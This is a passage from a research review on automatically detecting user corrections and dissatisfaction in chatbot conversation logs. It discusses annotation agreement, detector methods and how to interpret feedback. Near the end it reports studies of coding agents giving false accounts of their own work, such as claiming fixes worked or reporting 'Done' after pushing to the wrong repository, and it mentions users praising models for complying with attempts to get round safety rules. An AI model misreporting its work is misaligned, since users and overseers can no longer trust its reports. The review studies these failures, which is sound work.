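The agreement figure for grounding acts probably overstates how reliably people can apply the scheme. Three co-authors labelled 108 messages from 30 conversations, and at first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a "follow-up". They reached an average kappa of 0.71 only after discussing their disagreements and labelling the messages again. Annotators who hadn't taken part in that discussion might agree less often. The distinction they found hardest also affects how a conversation is judged, since Shaikh and colleagues treat a "follow-up"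 as a sign of success but a clarification as a sign that understanding is uncertain.

The two annotators in Liu and colleagues' paper, who were also among its authors, agreed slightly better with three labels than with two. More labels give more chances to disagree, but they can also lower the agreement expected by chance, which kappa corrects for. Suppose two readers each find feedback in 70% of messages and agree on 87.4% of all messages. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so kappa is 0.70. If they then divide the feedback into positive (10% of messages) and negative (60%) and never confuse the two, they still agree on 87.4%, but chance agreement falls to 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.46 and kappa rises to 0.77.

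People rarely mistake praise for a complaint, so adding the third label lowers agreement only a little. Choosing among the four types of complaint is harder, and kappa drops to 0.60, the top of the "moderate" range on the conventional scale that Healey and colleagues give. A researcher can therefore trust the count of negative feedback more than the breakdown into types.

For the realsim tags, the team compared a language model's labels with human labels on 90 conversations, two-thirds of them simulated, but they don't report how well people agreed with one another. *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2026) reports "considerable" reliability for its annotations of repairs in the NoXi calls, though language models agreed only weakly with the human labels.

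Annotators can also agree with each other and be wrong. Healey and two colleagues tested an earlier coding scheme of their own on 76 repairs that conversation analysts had already described in print. Coders who saw only the transcripts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76, but they chose the same category as the published analysis only 75% of the time, which leaves about 19 cases where they differed from the experts. There is evidence that annotators apply the chat schemes consistently, but little evidence that their labels are accurate, because nobody has a comparable set of expert readings for chat follow-ups.

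### The objection to coding

Conversation analysts have long warned that a speaker's wording doesn't prove what the speaker is doing. In *Practices and Actions*, Schegloff (1997) drew on about 1,350 possible cases of listeners starting a repair and concentrated on the "boundary cases", most of which looked like repairs but were not. Speakers can use "huh?", "who?" or a repeated phrase for other purposes, and they can start a repair with words that don't usually start one. He warned that a search for particular words would therefore collect the wrong cases.

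Schegloff meant turns for which the label "repair" would be incorrect. This objection is stronger than the point that a repair can also express doubt or disagreement, which an annotator could handle by adding a second label.

These cases are common enough to affect the counts. *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick, 2015), a study of conversation, identified 227 genuine cases of listeners starting a repair, plus a "substantial proportion" of cases in which speakers used the same forms for other actions, such as joking. Healey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about responses like "really?" and "you did?", which often express surprise. Some studies count them as repairs, while others, including Kendrick's, leave them out.

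A label for a single turn can also hide the fact that the label depends on the turns around it. In a German recording that Healey and colleagues analyse, two students are designing a dream flat. One says, "preferably square-shaped, right?" The other says, "The mirror", and the first replies, "No, the room." If "The mirror" was a check on what the first student meant, the second student started the repair. If it was meant as agreement, the first student started the repair after noticing a misunderstanding. The label for "No, the room" therefore depends on how an annotator reads "The mirror".

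Chat annotators face the same problem whenever a user repeats something. Shaikh and colleagues label a repeated request as a reformulation if the user is dealing with a failure, but repeating part of the other party's message can be an acknowledgement, which signals success. Annotators have to interpret the exchange before they choose a label, so the label isn't independent evidence for that interpretation.

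Healey and colleagues accept that coding loses detail, but they reply that close analysis has weaknesses too. Choosing and analysing four examples for their paper in the traditional way took them about twelve hours, whereas someone can learn a coding scheme and label the same four examples in under an hour. They also had to reject another example because they couldn't agree on it. Analysts who use the traditional method tend to pick clear or interesting cases, and nobody knows how typical those are.

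They also point to findings that nobody could have reached by studying examples one at a time. In large collections of conversation, about a third of turns contain a repair. In psychiatric consultations, patients were more likely to follow their treatment when there were more attempts to clarify what the psychiatrist was saying. A modest number of wrong labels needn't invalidate a comparison like this, as long as the errors are about equally common in each group.

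The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schegloff wanted researchers to combine formal analysis with the study of each case in its setting, and Healey and colleagues agree that the function of a repair is much harder to code than its form. They advise researchers to decide beforehand how much noise is acceptable for their question, and to let annotators give an ambiguous turn more than one label.

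That advice supports some uses of chat labels more than others. A company that compares two versions of its chatbot on similar requests can tolerate many mislabelled messages, provided the errors don't favour one version. A company that uses each label to judge a particular answer needs much more accurate labels, because a request for a longer story may be mistaken for a correction and count against a story the user enjoyed.

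Coders using Healey and colleagues' scheme consider later turns as well as earlier ones, and sometimes reverse a label once they see how the other person responded. A program that labels each follow-up as it arrives can't do this, because there is no response yet.

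## Detecting corrections automatically

Nobody can read a million conversations, so researchers who want to count corrections need programs to find them. The programs differ mainly in how much of the conversation they use:

| Detector | Input | Output | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prosodic | A recording of the follow-up | How likely it is to be a correction | Useless for typed messages |
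| Rephrase | The request and the follow-up | How similar they are | Flags a new request that resembles the old one |
| Keyword list | The follow-up | Match or no match | Flags "fix this bug" but not "no, I meant totals" |
| Trained classifier | The follow-up, sometimes with nearby turns | A label from a fixed list | Does badly on rare labels |
| Prompted language model | Some or all of the conversation, plus definitions of the labels | A label for each message, sometimes with an explanation | Misses corrections that aren't worded as corrections |

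### Sound and repetition

Early spoken dialogue systems often misrecognised speech, so their designers wanted to detect when a caller was correcting an error. Around 2000, Julia Hirschberg, Diane Litman and Marc Swerts studied calls to an experimental system that gave train times. Callers correcting it tended to speak louder, more slowly and at a higher pitch, and the system misrecognised these corrections more often than other turns. The researchers trained a program on such features, as well as the recent dialogue and the system's confidence in the words it had recognised. At its best, the program misclassified about 16% of turns, compared with 26–29% for simple baselines.

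Prosody (pitch, loudness and timing) is still useful when there is a recording. *Mm, Wat?* (Ngo, Rollet and colleagues, 2025) found that prosody complemented linguistic cues in detecting when listeners start a repair in Dutch conversation.

Developers of voice assistants also looked for repetition. If someone says "Play Maria" and a few seconds later "Play Ave Maria", the assistant probably chose the wrong song. A rephrase detector compares the wording of the two requests and the time between them. But "Set a timer for five minutes" and "Set a timer for ten minutes" are just as similar, and the user may want both timers. The detector would miss the correction "No, the younger sister" after a question about the princess in *Frozen*, because the two share almost no words.

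Chat logs contain no sound, and typed words don't need recognising. Of these early clues, only repetition and the history of the conversation remain.

### Keyword lists

The easiest way to find corrections in text is to search for words that people use to make them. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PersonaForge* with 16,000 sessions in which people worked with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a command line. Their search terms include "wrong", "mistake", "error", "failed", "try again", "fix", "you missed" and "not what I meant", with Chinese equivalents. The paper reports that users explicitly asked for corrections in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message.

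Many of these words are common in ordinary requests to an agent. "Fix the login page" and "What does this error mean?" would both count as corrections, even if the agent had made no mistakes.

The paper's figures suggest that false alarms could be a serious problem. Lv and colleagues compare the 38.7% with a rate of 2.0% in sessions with only one user message. The second figure should be zero, because they say they count only messages after the first. Most likely, some opening messages contained a listed word. If so, 2.0% is a rough false-alarm rate, since an opening message has no earlier answer to correct.

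Suppose that follow-ups also set off false alarms 2% of the time. Even if nobody corrected anything, the list would flag about 17% of sessions with ten user messages (the median for the longer sessions) and about 40% of sessions with 26 (the average). The real false-alarm rate for follow-ups could be lower or higher, but longer sessions would still show a higher correction rate because they contain more messages to search.

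The team also used keywords to sort the corrections by cause. The largest group was "context loss", meaning that the agent had forgotten something, with 7,000 messages, compared with 2,100 for "wrong approach". But "again" was one of the keywords for context loss, so every message flagged for "try again" went into that group, whether or not the agent had forgotten anything.

A list also misses corrections that use other words. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) gives seven examples of students correcting or revising a request after ChatGPT misread it, such as "no i mean without using boolean". All seven contain "i mean" or "i meant", and none contains a term that Lv and colleagues print. Adding "I mean" to the list would catch these seven, but not "No, it's Anna" or "I said YES or NO only."

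### Classifiers trained on examples

Researchers can label some messages and train a program to tell them apart, instead of choosing the words to search for themselves. In *Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2025) compared this approach with pattern matching for finding turns that question or challenge a word's meaning. They used American phone calls, British recordings such as conversations and lectures, and Reddit debates. An earlier search for phrases such as "What do you mean by" had produced 7,779 candidates, of which only 661 (8.5%) were genuine.

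They scored the programs with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program with 60% precision and 67% recall has an F1 of 0.63. In a test with 98 genuine cases among 4,410 candidates, the best of the trained classifiers reached an F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.12 for a method based on the patterns. Three open language models, given instructions and at most a few examples, scored no higher than 0.12.

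The classifiers generally did best when given a single sentence and worse when also given the surrounding turns. But the researchers had used the annotators' marks or the pattern match to choose that sentence, which wouldn't be possible with a fresh log, so the result doesn't show that context is unhelpful.

### Prompted models and an easy test

Most recent studies of chat logs use a general language model, with a prompt that defines the labels. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a whole conversation and asked it to label every user message after the first. They tested it in two ways:

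| | Turns known to contain feedback | Fully annotated conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model read | Three messages, the last of which was feedback | The whole conversation |
| Precision | 100% | 61.1% |
| Recall | 69.2% | 35.9% |

The first test is misleading because every message the model had to label contained feedback. False positives were impossible, so a program that flagged every message would have had perfect precision and recall.

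The recall figure is probably inflated as well. The easy test used turns from an earlier project whose annotators didn't label every turn and may have picked out the clearer cases. For the second test, Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up in each conversation, so they had to include mild or indirect feedback. The model also had to keep track of a longer conversation in that test.

The published scores imply that about 67% of the messages in the second test contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have given a precision of about 67%, higher than the model's 61.1%. The model flagged 36% of the messages with feedback and about 47% of those without.

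These figures may contain a mistake. The table gives an accuracy of 41.6% for separating feedback from no feedback, but 55.4% for choosing among positive, negative and no feedback. Any correct three-way answer also gives the correct two-way answer, so the two-way accuracy can't be lower unless the results come from separate runs. Whatever the explanation, the second test gives no evidence that the model could recognise feedback reliably, and the first test alone would not have shown this.

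Shaikh and colleagues got better results with the same model and their own labels. They tested it on all 108 messages from 30 conversations, including the assistant's messages:

| Label | Messages | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next turn | 38 | 0.84 |
| Overresponse | 21 | 0.76 |
| "Follow-up" | 17 | 0.80 |
| Reformulation | 11 | 0.78 |
| Repair | 10 | 0.74 |
| Clarification | 7 | 0.67 |
| Acknowledgement | 4 | 0.67 |
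| Average (macro F1) | | 0.75 |

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of each label's F1 score, so four acknowledgements count as much as 38 next turns. This prevents common labels from dominating the result, but it makes the average depend heavily on the few messages with rare labels.

The score for repairs is especially fragile because the test contained only ten. An F1 of 0.74 could mean that the model found seven of them and raised two false alarms, or that it found all ten and raised seven false alarms, and the difference would matter a great deal to a developer. In the first case, finding one more repair would have raised the score to 0.80.

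A much larger study has the opposite gap in its evidence. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used Qwen3-30B, an open model, to label 489,283 follow-ups from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had posted publicly. Their labels are stricter than "negative feedback":

- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?"
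- **Challenging:** the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a specific alternative.
- **Accepting:** the user carries on without doing either.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer made no claim that could be checked, or the user's reply doesn't engage with it or is too vague to interpret, such as a bare "ok".

A message that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging. Rules like this settle many borderline cases in advance, which may be one reason the model did well. A person who couldn't see the model's labels gave the same label to 92% of the sampled messages it had labeled challenging, 89% of those labeled checking and 81% of those labeled accepting.

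These figures measure only precision. Biswas and Lin say they can't report recall, but their results do limit how low it could be. The model labelled about 263,000 follow-ups as accepting, and if 19% of those labels are wrong, about 50,000 messages were mislabelled. In the worst case, all of them were checks or challenges, as were the 8% of "not qualifying" messages whose label the reviewer rejected. The model would then have found only about 60% of the checks and challenges in the data. Recall could be much higher, depending on what the reviewer thought those messages were.

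### One message after three answers

Suppose a user types "Millimetres, please." A keyword list finds nothing in this message. A language model that sees only these two words can tell that the user wants millimetres, but not whether the system has made a mistake. These made-up conversations show why:

| Request | Answer | What the follow-up is doing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Plot rainfall by month in millimetres." | A chart in centimetres | Correcting the answer |
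| "Plot rainfall by month." | "Would you like millimetres or inches?" | Answering the system's question |
| "Plot rainfall by month." | A chart in inches | Unclear: the user may think inches were a poor choice or may just want another version |

A detector that reads only the follow-up has to label it the same way in all three conversations, so it will either raise a false alarm in the second or miss the correction in the first. Adding the request helps because it shows that the first user had already asked for millimetres. But the user might be repeating the unit because the chart was in centimetres or because the system had asked to confirm it, and the detector needs the system's answer to tell these cases apart.

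Earlier messages in a conversation can also show how a user normally writes. Saito and colleagues found that a change in a user's behaviour or style may help reveal dissatisfaction, and a system can't detect such a change from one message.

But a model may not make good use of the context it has. In *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, Ngo and colleagues asked language models to reason step by step about repairs in French and Dutch conversations. The models' labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators, particularly on the turns in which listeners signalled trouble. The models' explanations showed that they relied more on particular words than on what was happening in the conversation. The explanations were also plausible but misleading about what the speakers were doing, so a developer can't check a label just by reading the model's reasons for it.

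Context can also introduce a new kind of error. A model that is given a faulty chart might label the next message as a correction because of the fault, even if the user never noticed it. The label would then reflect the model's assessment of the answer rather than the user's. Something similar may have happened when GPT-5.1 was shown advice on a search function and read the user's line of code as dissatisfaction.

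### The right family but the wrong act

Language models are much better at recognising the general type of an utterance than its exact function. For *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, label sentences from online discussions. On a sample of 85 sentences, its agreement with human labels was moderate when there were 51 categories (kappa = 0.53). When the researchers merged these into five, such as statements and attempts to get someone to do something, kappa rose to 0.88.

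The higher figure is less useful here because a model could put every message in the right broad category and still be unable to separate corrections from continuations. "Plot totals, not averages" and "Plot the temperature too" are both attempts to get the system to do something, and "No, it's Anna" and "Anna is my favourite" are both statements, but only the first message in each pair is a correction.

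In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in recordings of 33 appointments where clinicians tested patients' memory and reasoning. They had models with 8 to 30 billion parameters choose among 56 dialogue acts. The best accuracy was 48%, and the best macro F1 was only 0.207.

In most of the errors, the models confused labels from the same family. They often labelled a check on understanding as an ordinary yes-or-no question. When they mislabelled an elaboration, they called it a plain statement 74% of the time. A chatbot user who writes "So these are averages?" might be checking their understanding or starting a complaint, and a detector that records only a question doesn't distinguish the two.

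Some of the difficulty comes from the labels, which people apply inconsistently. The three human annotators agreed on 71% of utterances, with a multi-annotator kappa of 0.46, so the models can hardly be expected to match the labels.

But that can't explain all of it, because RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller language model from 2019, did better. The researchers trained it on 5,000 labelled utterances and tested it on 2,500 from other patients. It reached 68% accuracy, compared with 42% for a version of LLaMA that had no training on these appointments. RoBERTa had seen thousands of examples of how these annotators used the labels, which a written definition may not convey. Its macro F1 was still only 0.266, so the rare acts remained hard.

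### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the strongest models have improved a lot since then. Two studies from September 2026 suggest that these models now match human annotators when a correction is explicit, but still miss much of what users leave implicit. Neither study directly tests how well the models detect users' corrections.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) compared how experts and AI models judged whether an AI system had corrected a false assumption in a conversation about an image. Two experts labelled 360 responses and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts almost as well, with kappas between 0.83 and 0.86. The two models agreed more closely with each other, at 0.96, so using one to check the other may not reveal the errors they share.

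In this task, the annotator decides whether the system corrects the assumption, and can do so by looking for a specific statement. This is more like finding "No, it's Anna" than interpreting "What about the younger sister?"

Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, tested a less visible kind of problem. In one of their examples, a user plans a trip for his wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The new request sounds like a normal continuation, but it doesn't fit a family holiday. Models had to separate such implicit conflicts from explicit revisions, such as "change it to", and from normal dialogue. The results below are for 100 conversations, 60 of which contained an implicit conflict:

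| Model | Recall for implicit conflicts | Average recall for the other two categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 53.3% | 82.5% |

The models often classified the conflicts they missed as normal dialogue. Average recall for implicit conflicts was 25% across the 16 models tested.

These users contradict their own earlier requests, which is different from correcting an answer, but a detector needs a similar ability in both cases. It has to recognize from the conversation history that an ordinary-sounding message doesn't fit, without relying on words like "no" or "wrong".

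Training on the specific task seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on artificial conversations with known labels. On their full set of 300 conversations, the trained model reached a macro F1 of at least 79.5%, compared with 72.3% for Kimi K2.6, a far larger model given only instructions. The weak results in the table may therefore be due as much to how researchers use these models as to limits on what the models could learn to do.

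Researchers are already using newer models to label chat logs. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used gpt-5.6-luna to sort follow-ups into those that extend the previous task, retry it, ask for a variant or start something new. It set a confidence threshold of 0.7 for the labels, but a high-confidence label can still be wrong, especially for a message like "Shorter" that could fit more than one category.

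A fair test of any of these models would include messages it didn't flag as well as those it did. Biswas and Lin propose one in which at least two people independently label a sample of both, without seeing the model's answers. The sample would deliberately include more difficult cases than a normal log, such as corrections phrased as questions and very short acknowledgements, so researchers would have to adjust for that before using it to estimate how many corrections the model misses in practice.

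## From a detected correction to a verdict on the answer

Suppose a detector made no mistakes and flagged only real corrections. A developer would still have to decide what each one means for the answer before it. There are four possible conclusions, and each calls for a different response:

| Conclusion | Example after a chart of rainfall | How to check it | What the developer might change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
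| The user is dissatisfied | "This is useless." | Ask the user | Unclear from this alone |
| The answer is wrong | "July was 80 mm, not 8." | Compare the chart with the user's table | The system's accuracy |
| The request was unclear | "No, I meant totals." | Reread the request | How often the system asks before it answers |
| The user's taste differs from other people's | "I can't stand bar charts." | Ask other users | The settings for this user |

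Several of these can be true at once, but none implies the others. For example, Saito and colleagues describe a Japanese user who asked ChatGPT about a television drama. It replied that it had found no confirmed plans to repeat the drama on broadcast television. The user wrote, "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television." This is an explicit correction, yet the user hadn't marked the answer as dissatisfying.

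### Checking follow-ups against users' own reports

Most tests of detectors compare a program's labels with those of annotators, who are also guessing what the user felt. Saito and colleagues could compare their programs' labels with the users' own, because they used data from *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Kim's team paid people to look back over their last 30 days of ChatGPT conversations, share some in which an answer had disappointed them, and mark each disappointing answer.

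The English part of the data has 824 user messages from 107 conversations. Saito's team counted a message as dissatisfied if it came straight after an answer that the user had marked, which gave 147 messages, or 17.8%. Participants chose these conversations because something had gone wrong, so that figure isn't a rate for ordinary use.

The team scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve. A detector gives every message a score, and whoever uses it has to choose a cutoff above which a message counts as dissatisfied. A lower cutoff catches more of the dissatisfied messages but usually lets in more false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible cutoff, and the area under it is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%:

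area ≈ Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

P_k and R_k are the precision and recall when the detector flags its k highest-scoring messages. Suppose it ranks five messages, and only the first and third come from dissatisfied users. Flagging the top message gives 50% recall at 100% precision, and flagging the top three gives 100% recall at 67% precision. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 83%. A detector that ranked messages at random would score about 17.8% on this data, because about that share of the messages above any cutoff would come from dissatisfied users.

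Here are the scores for three of the methods:

| What the detector read | GPT-5.1, given only instructions | BERT-small, trained on part of the data | Local outlier factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer only | 20.3% | 32.0% | 26.2% |
| The follow-up only | 25.9% | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| The answer and the follow-up | 19.9% | 33.0% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous message and the follow-up | 23.7% | 33.2% | 32.8% |

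BERT-small is a language model far smaller than GPT-5.1, and local outlier factor is a method for finding messages unlike the others around them. Their best scores, 33.2% and 32.8%, are nearly twice the random score but still low. GPT-5.1 scored at most 26.1%, even with two worked examples. It may have been at a disadvantage if it gave only a yes or no for each message, because that leaves almost no choice of cutoff.

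BERT-small predicted dissatisfaction almost as well from the answer alone as it did with the follow-up. The difference was about one point, which is smaller than the variation between the five random splits of the data. Messages from one conversation could also end up in both the training and the test set, so the model may have partly learned to recognise conversations that had gone badly.

GPT-5.1 was worse at classifying follow-ups when it was also given the answer. For example, it misclassified a line of code sent in reply to advice about a search function, though it had classified the same line correctly without the advice. Saito and colleagues think it may have treated the lack of connection between the code and the advice as a sign of dissatisfaction.

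Some of these errors would be hard for anyone to avoid. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, got ten, and wrote "5 more". That user had marked the ten as dissatisfying, but someone enjoying the list could have written the same words. The "dissatisfied" label also covers messages from users who disliked the last answer but moved on without mentioning it, so the message may contain no clue.

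The useful clues may also differ between languages. Including the user's previous message helped the outlier method in English, but made little difference in Polish and slightly lowered the scores in Japanese. Including the answer was more useful in both of those languages. The Polish and Japanese samples had only 152 and 192 messages, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What dissatisfied users do

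Kim and colleagues also asked participants how they had tried to fix each problem, and sorted the responses into five groups:

| What the user did | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelled out the request | 38.4% | Asking for a dinner menu, then for a healthy one with tomatoes |
| Nothing to address the problem | 34.4% | Ending the conversation |
| Pointed out or queried an error | 15.3% | "Are you sure?" |
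| Repeated the request or asked for more | 9.4% | "Another" |
| Changed the task or split it up | 2.5% | Settling for 2021 figures when the latest aren't available |

Only about one response in six pointed to an error, so a detector that looks for "that's wrong" would miss most of the dissatisfaction in this data. The largest group contains requests for more detail or a different format, which a satisfied user building on the answer could also make.

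Participants who rated their knowledge of language models as high pointed out or queried an error in 19% of their responses, compared with 6% for those who rated it as low. Those with low self-rated knowledge were also more likely to do nothing (39% compared with 31%). A developer who learns only from explicit corrections will therefore get more feedback from experienced users than from beginners.

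Users are usually dissatisfied for reasons other than a false statement. In Kim's data, 32% of complaints were about a misunderstood intention, 20.5% about an answer that was too general or unoriginal, and 20% about format or tone. Only 16% were about inaccurate information, though users rated those problems the most serious, at an average of 6.5 out of 10.

*MonitrLLM*, a later study by Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern. The researchers built a browser extension that lets people submit a ChatGPT conversation with a note on what they wanted and how it went. In a two-week trial, 25 students contributed 194 usable conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating indicated one, which gave 45 failures. A third of these were misinterpretations, and 16% were factual errors.

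Both samples are small, participants chose which conversations to share, and Kim's data come only from GPT-3.5. Even so, neither study supports treating a dissatisfied message as a report that the answer was false.

### Failures without a correction

Of the students' conversations with at least one follow-up, 30% failed, compared with 12% of those that ended after one answer. A follow-up is therefore some evidence of trouble, but most conversations with follow-ups still went well. About nine of the 45 failures were in single-answer conversations, which had no later message for a detector to classify.

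Other students wrote back several times and then gave up. One, who had been debugging code for some time, decided that it "was too much work to continue troubleshooting". A user's last message before giving up may be an ordinary request, so a reader who sees no complaint after it could easily assume that the final answer worked.

Kim's paper reports that users never resolved 72% of the problems in its data. Its other figures imply about 62%, because users tried to fix 66% of the problems and succeeded with 58% of those. On either figure, when a user stops writing after a disappointing answer, the problem probably remains.

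Users can also start again in a new conversation. Among WildChat users with more than one session, Shaikh and colleagues classed 10.7% of sessions as restarts, which the user began by repairing or rewording a request they had made within the previous 30 minutes.

A log that stores each conversation separately doesn't show when a user restarts. The old conversation ends without a complaint, and the correction looks like the first request in a new one. A developer can recover some restarts by linking a user's sessions, but this misses people who come back an hour later or try a different chatbot. It may also count satisfied users who make a similar request to get a second version.

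Users can't correct errors they don't notice, so Ojewale and colleagues regard their count of seven conversations with factual errors as a minimum. Even errors that users notice may not show in the log. One student sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and described the answers as "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". Nothing in the transcript marked the conversation as a failure. Across all 194 conversations, the average rating was 4.19 out of 5, although nearly a quarter had failed.

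### When the user is mistaken

A user who disputes an answer may be wrong. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured how much real users' objections depend on whether the system is right. Huang used WildChat conversations in which a user stated an opinion or belief and the system clearly challenged or endorsed it. One language model judged both whether the system's position was correct and whether the user pushed back in the next message, by doubting or rejecting what the system had said or by insisting on their own view.

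| What the system did | Pushback when the system was judged correct | Pushback when it was judged incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users pushed back somewhat more when the system was wrong, but whether it had disagreed with them mattered more. They pushed back more when it correctly challenged them than when it incorrectly endorsed what they said. If a developer counted every objection against the answer, a system that rightly contradicted its users would look worse than one that wrongly agreed with them.

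These rates also show how little a single objection can prove. Suppose, as an assumption, that half of all challenges are incorrect. When a user pushes back on one, the chance that it was incorrect rises only to

0.238 / (0.238 + 0.193) = 55%

The judgements of correctness are uncertain, though. Huang had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, relabel a sample of the challenges, and the two sets of labels agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52). By the second model's labels, users pushed back on 13.8% of correct challenges and 26.6% of incorrect ones, which would raise the 55% to about 66%. The system's position also wasn't assigned at random, so the topics it was wrong about may differ in other ways from those it was right about.

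Users can also be mistaken about what the system can do. Someone who believes a chatbot can open files on their computer may complain when it asks them to paste in the text. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found signs of at least one misconception in 450 of 754 programming conversations from WildChat. A language model had picked out likely cases first, so the true rate is probably much lower. The researchers also had to infer what users believed from what they typed. Such a complaint may show that the product needs a clearer explanation of its limits, but it doesn't show that a different answer would have been better.

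### Praise for a bad answer

Approval can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues automatically scored requests for how toxic they were, meaning hostile or offensive. In both WildChat and the LMSYS log, requests that came before praise were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise the system for going along with inappropriate requests. In the LMSYS log, many of these requests were attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and the praise encouraged the model to continue.

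The differences in toxicity were small, and the team identified the praise with the same kind of automatic labelling that did badly in the team's own tests. But whatever the exact numbers, a user may sincerely write "Great, keep going" after an answer that the developer never wants the system to give again.

People can also prefer a false answer to an honest refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 Americans each read 18 questions with an AI system's replies. Some replies were true and some were false, and most participants also saw two or four in which the system said it was unable to answer. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and rated the true and false ones for accuracy.

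Participants could partly tell true answers from false ones. On average, they rated true answers about 0.8 points higher for accuracy and about 0.75 points higher for satisfaction. They were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Plain refusals averaged about 1.2 out of 5. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but had no clear effect when they were more frequent.

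The participants hadn't asked the questions themselves and had nothing to lose from a false answer, so they may have minded errors less than a real user would. With that caveat, an annoyed reply to "I'm unable to answer" is poor evidence that the system should have guessed. Annoyance at refusals probably doesn't explain much of the negative feedback in the two public logs, because Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of the answers they sampled were refusals. It could matter more for a system that refuses more often.

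### Corrections that apply to one person

A correction such as the request to make the pasta recipe vegan may suit the user who made it but be bad advice for the next one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the negative feedback, and it classified only 47.9% as useful for everyone who asks the same question.

One person reviewed 165 of these decisions and judged 7.3% to be incorrect, but didn't know enough about the subject to judge another 6.7%. The model was fairly good at this task, at least by one reviewer's standards.

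A message had to be both useful and general to be accepted, so the 47.9% is not the share of criticised answers that were bad. A user may be right to say "That's wrong" without giving the developer any information about how to fix the answer. A request can also be useful to everyone even if the first answer wasn't poor.

It is also hard to say where personal taste begins. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common wish, but only 49% mentioned it, and most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers.

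People who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, others expert opinions, and others unpopular views. One user may object that an answer about diet "just repeats the official line", while another may have wanted exactly that. Both could say they want the truth, so a model that sorts feedback into general and personal has to decide whose standard counts.

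### Corrections backed by a test

An objection is much stronger evidence of an error when the user has checked the answer against something outside the conversation. Users of coding agents often do this, because they can run the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its own work and the agent then admitted the mistake.

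In one case, the user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code and wrote that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the agent looked again, it found that its code was discarding every database command. Another user rebuilt the program after a supposed fix, tried it again and reported that it was "broken still".

These messages describe what happened when someone tried the fix. A reader has to trust the user's account of what they ran and saw, but not their opinion of the code. A failed run shows only that the fix didn't solve the problem in this user's setup. The remaining fault could be in the agent's code, an older file, or the user's settings, so the answer wasn't necessarily bad.

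The agent's admission is weaker evidence, since a model may give in to a user who is wrong. Yang's team therefore compared each disputed claim with the record of what the agent had done. They could establish what was wrong with 339 of the 395 claims. The records were inconclusive for the other 56, even though the user had objected and the agent had agreed.

Users who were right didn't always sound unhappy. The team used a language model to label the emotion in users' messages and then reviewed the labels. While users were dealing with false reports, 40% of their messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. From the published counts, 139 of the 188 messages that first challenged a claim expressed dissatisfaction, so a detector that relied on it would miss about a quarter of these well-founded challenges. One user whose agent had miscounted a to-do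 list just asked, "wait, how did we suddenly go from 6 pending to 14?"

Few users check everything. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of a separate sample of 435 reports by coding agents. Some of these claims are hard to spot without opening the program. For example, one agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when users had to press a button to load more. A developer can't take a user's silence after such a report as confirmation that it was correct.

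Passing tests can also be misleading. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong repository, which the tests didn't check.

Outside programming, users have fewer ways to check an answer, and the checks they do have may prove less. One of the students in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* told ChatGPT, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The friend's mark is some outside evidence, but a student can get 84 with several wrong answers, and the friend's answer to this question could have been one of them.

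### How much one flag is worth

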